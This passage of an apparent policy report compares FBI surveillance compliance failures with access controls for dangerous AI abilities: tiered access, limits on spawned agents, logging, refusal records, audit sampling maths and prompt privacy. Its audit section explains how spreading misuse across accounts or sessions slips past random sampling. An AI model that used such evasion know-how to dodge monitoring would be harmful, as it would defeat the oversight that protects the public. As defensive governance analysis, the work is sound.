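| Searches included surveillance data by default | Approved users get hazardous abilities without asking for them | Keep these abilities off until a user turns them on for a task | Send stand-in requests from approved accounts that have not turned them on, and count the answers |
| One reason covered thousands of names | One approval covers a large group of agents | Approve named targets, a maximum number of agents and an end date | Start agents on an approved dummy server and see whether they can attack a second one |
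| Staff picked vague reasons, or gave them after searching | A customer writes "security research" once, on the application | Require a specific, checkable reason before hazardous use | Draw a random sample of reasons and try to confirm the client, system and dates |
| A filter tool ran searches that nobody logged | Users reach the same ability through chat, a coding tool or a partner's product | Log the ability wherever someone uses it | Run one stand-in task by every route and look for each run in the log |
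| Staff labelled searches on Americans as foreign | Software labels a hazardous request harmless | Audit a random sample of "harmless" traffic | Relabel the sample without seeing the software's labels, and compare |
| The FBI kept no list of refused requests | The company discards rejected applications and blocked requests | Record every refusal, the reason and any reversal | Submit applications that should fail, then look for them in the records |
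| Auditors and the people they audited had the same boss | Safety reviewers answer to the head of the product | Have reviewers report to the board or an outside body | Trace past disputes and see who could overrule the reviewers |

Only the controls in the first three rows of the table would directly stop misuse. Logging, sampling and records of refusals mainly help a company see what is going wrong, so a company that adopted just the cheapest controls might learn about its failures without preventing many of them.

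### Switching dangerous abilities off

A company can leave a dangerous ability out of a model, or include it and restrict who can use it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, describes evidence for the first approach. Two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers withheld certain viral data from training. A jailbreak can't bring out knowledge a model never acquired. However, the model also becomes less useful to legitimate virologists, who would need a separate one.

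A switch keeps the ability available to people with a good reason to use it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to giving defenders better AI tools than attackers, recommends denying access by default only for extremely dangerous cyber abilities, such as giving poorly resourced hackers the powers of a nation state. Even then, it suggests that developers look for ways to help selected defenders, for instance by hosting the system and letting them use it through a secure connection.

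The guide also advises developers to judge a model by its most dangerous skill, because averaging its scores would obscure that skill. If a model scores 2 out of 6 in one area of hacking and 5 in another, the developer should restrict it as a 5.

### One approval, many agents

A security tester can now give one instruction to an AI system that starts dozens of agents, each of which sends its own requests. This resembles an FBI batch query but could be worse, because an agent may discover new systems and test those too, while the FBI's list of names stayed the same during the search.

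An approval should therefore specify which systems the agents may access. Any agent started by another should have the same limits and count towards the number the customer may run. Otherwise a customer with permission to run ten agents could run more than a thousand by having each one start a hundred others.

The end date of an approval is easy to forget. FBI approvals last at most 180 days, and in the year after RISAA, auditors found two sensitive searches run under expired approvals. An AI company can have its software stop the work when an approval expires.

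Software can also check what users do against what they said, which would have caught the FBI searches that left out approved limits. If a tester's stated reason covers one hospital's server, an AI service could block a request about a different hospital, or at least ask the tester about it. Written reasons would then be considerably more useful than they have been at the FBI, and a lawyer wouldn't have to read every one.

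### Logging the ability

The FBI's unlogged filter tool looked like a sorting tool but worked like a search. AI companies could make a similar mistake in many more places, because they sell the same models through several products and platforms.

Platforms can keep records for different lengths of time. Ansari found that Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on its cloud service, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. For most other models, Google's monitoring tier keeps them for 90 days. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can choose to have none kept. An investigator looking into a two-month-old attack might therefore find the evidence on one platform but not on another.

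The platforms also filter content differently. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers adjust how readily it blocks several kinds of harmful content. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but a customer's software has to call it separately. A requirement to log every request for a working attack on a computer system would apply on every platform, while a requirement to log every use of the moderation service would miss software that never calls it.

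A rule about working attacks is harder to follow because someone has to decide what counts as one. The FBI had the same trouble deciding what counted as a query. An AI company could start with a short list of clear cases and add to it whenever auditors find a new route to the same result.

### Refusals and reviewers

The FBI's reasons for not listing refused requests are even less convincing for AI. A refused FBI request usually comes from an honest agent with a weak case, but a refused AI request may be an attacker's first attempt. A list of refusals could show that an applicant rejected in March gained access under another name in May, or that the company's sales department had a refusal reversed.

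Honest customers would benefit too, because the refusals would show when a filter keeps blocking hospitals that are trying to check their own repairs.

Someone then has to act on what the records show. For the FBI, this is largely the job of NSD, which is outside the bureau and reports violations to a court. Most AI companies' reviewers have no court to report to, but a company can let them suspend a customer without asking the people who sell to that customer. It could also let them tell an outside auditor when someone overrules them. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because even reviewers who report to the board would still work for a company that wants revenue.

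### What 98.6 percent compliance would mean

In the year after RISAA, 98.6 percent of the FBI's labelled searches on Americans complied with the rules. If an AI programme did equally well, 10,000 uses would leave

10,000 × (1 − 0.986) = 140 violations.

That compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the violations were. Most of the FBI's violations were slips, and only about 20 in 10,000 searches lacked enough facts to justify them. For an AI company, 140 late forms would be a minor problem, but its compliance rate would be the same if one of those 140 violations had instead helped someone make a biological weapon.

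A useful report would therefore count violations by how much harm they did or could have done. It would also list the uses the company could not count. In testimony to Congress, the Brennan Center (2026) called this kind of gap an "enormous caveat" to the FBI's good results.

### What random audits can catch

No company could have a lawyer read every AI request, so auditors will have to sample. Suppose they choose a share *s* of all uses at random and always recognise a bad one when they see it. Each bad use has a chance of 1 − *s* of escaping. If someone makes *k* bad uses, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is

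1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Share audited | 1 bad use | 10 bad uses | 60 bad uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A random audit of 5 percent of uses would very probably catch an employee who misused a model 60 times, but would almost certainly miss someone who did it once. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single bad use, auditors would have to check 95 percent of all uses.

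Auditing can also find bad uses late. If auditors review 5 percent of uses, the first bad use they see will on average be the twentieth. That delay may be acceptable when an employee keeps using a security model on private projects, but auditing is useless against someone who needs only one answer.

Real auditors will also miss some of the bad uses they read. If they recognise only half, a 5 percent audit works like a perfect 2.5 percent one, and the chance of catching the person with 60 bad uses falls from 95 to 78 percent. A careful attacker could do better by spreading those uses across 60 accounts. The auditors would probably catch one account but might never connect it to the rest.

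An audit's chance of catching misuse depends on whether auditors sample individual requests or whole sessions. If a user makes 60 bad requests in one session, auditors who sample 5 percent of requests have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, while auditors who sample 5 percent of sessions have a 5 percent chance of picking that session. But a single request may look innocent without the rest of the conversation, so the best approach is probably to sample requests and then read the whole session around any that look odd.

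The same formula helps estimate the share of hazardous requests in traffic that software has labelled harmless. Suppose auditors check 3,000 of these requests at random and find none hazardous. If one in 1,000 were hazardous, the chance of finding none would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. But even at one in 10,000, a service that handles ten million such requests would let through 1,000 hazardous ones.

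Random audits can't replace software that screens everything, but they can show how often the software is wrong. For the few most dangerous AI capabilities, a company could copy the FBI's current practice and have someone review every use.

### The burden on defenders

Every form and approval slows down defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* supports restricted access but concedes that the complexity of such a system could delay legitimate defenders. It also warns of an "offensive overhang", in which governments and large projects advance quickly with powerful models that ordinary defenders never get to use. If someone then steals one of these models, those defenders will be less prepared than if they had had access from the start.

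FBI witnesses had similar worries, and the burden is real, but much of it is avoidable. An AI company can ask for one specific reason per project and none for ordinary coding. NSD's lawyers now read the notes of the FBI's internal auditors before contacting an analyst, so she doesn't have to answer the same questions twice. An AI company and a customer's own security team could share notes in the same way.

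Emergencies need separate treatment. An FBI analyst can search before getting approval if someone's life may be at risk, and a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack should have a similar option. Attackers would also claim emergencies, so an AI company could limit the exception to organisations it has already verified, working on their own systems, and ask for an explanation the next day.

The forms are a fairly small part of the problem for many defenders. When Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wrote their memo, Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They also note that hospitals and utilities can't easily interrupt their systems to install every fix. Cheaper models and more staff would help these organisations more than abolishing the logs.

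### The privacy of prompts

People tell AI models things they would not put in a bank transfer. De Mello Barreto stresses that conversations with AI can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships. An AI company that logs prompts to prevent misuse therefore also builds a large, searchable store of private communications, much like the one the FBI misused.

American law doesn't settle how far a government could go in requiring such logs. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the law that makes banks keep records, noting that the government still needed legal process to see the records and that the rules covered specific kinds of transactions. More recently, the court has given stronger protection to digital data that reveals much about someone's life. De Mello Barreto thinks that broad monitoring of AI users might therefore be unconstitutional, although a narrower scheme could survive.

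The law on child abuse material offers a possible compromise, since companies must report what they find but don't have to look for it. Courts have upheld this partly because a company that chooses to search is acting for itself and not for the government. But if AI companies had to report only the misuse they discover, they could avoid reporting by looking less, or by moving their models onto users' own devices, where they would see nothing.

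A narrower system could search only for signs of catastrophic misuse and delete everything else after a fixed time. De Mello Barreto suggests further protections, including a ban on using the data for other purposes, an independent board to stop the monitoring from expanding, and a right for users to sue if someone improperly reads or shares their data. The ban on other uses would be especially valuable because, without it, police who first asked for conversations about viruses might later ask for conversations about tax.

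Auditing traffic classified as harmless is the hardest control to defend on privacy grounds, because it means reading the conversations of people nobody suspects. A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names, sampling mainly from accounts with access to dangerous abilities, and using planted test requests instead of real conversations where they would provide the same information. It should also require reviewers to give a reason before opening a conversation, and have someone else check that reason. The remaining intrusion seems justified for screening the most dangerous abilities, but not for catching students who cheat on essays.

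### Small firms and foreign users

Vetting favours organisations that already look respectable. A two-person firm may be skilled but lack the certificates, lawyers and security department that a large bank has. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that restricted access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. It singles out water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities, which attackers often target and which can seldom afford even basic protection.

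There is still a serious argument for starting with large firms. When a company that makes an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the system benefits, including schools that could never have got access themselves. Large firms are also often better at protecting their accounts. But starting with them doesn't help a water utility whose problem is a badly configured pump controller that no software company will inspect.

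Hosted access can make the choice less stark by letting developers admit more people. Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk for biological AI tools and would openly release only those at the lowest. For the others, they would set easier entry requirements for people who use a tool on the developer's servers than for people who want their own copy, because the developer can watch for misuse. Google DeepMind does something like this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the model.

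*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on academic promotion committees, says that these committees reward researchers for releasing models openly and rarely give them credit for running a managed service. Running one for years is also expensive. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer cheap or free hosting to developers who follow suitable access rules. That would address the cost but not the promotion incentives.

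Restricting access by nationality raises a different problem. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. After the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, allied countries had good reason to doubt that American companies could promise them lasting access. RUSI expects this to push some of them towards Chinese open models. If it does, the restrictions will have moved users to models that no company can monitor.

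A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, would have the US administration decide which qualified defenders get full-strength cyber tools. A government knows more than an AI company about which power stations and hospitals matter most. But it could favour its contractors and allies, so it would need to publish its criteria and allow appeals, as a company should.

Records of refusals would let outsiders check for unfairness. A company could publish how long applications take and how many it accepts, broken down by the applicant's size and country. An evaluator could also submit pairs of test applications with equally good evidence, one from a large American firm and one from a small foreign firm, and see whether the company accepts both.
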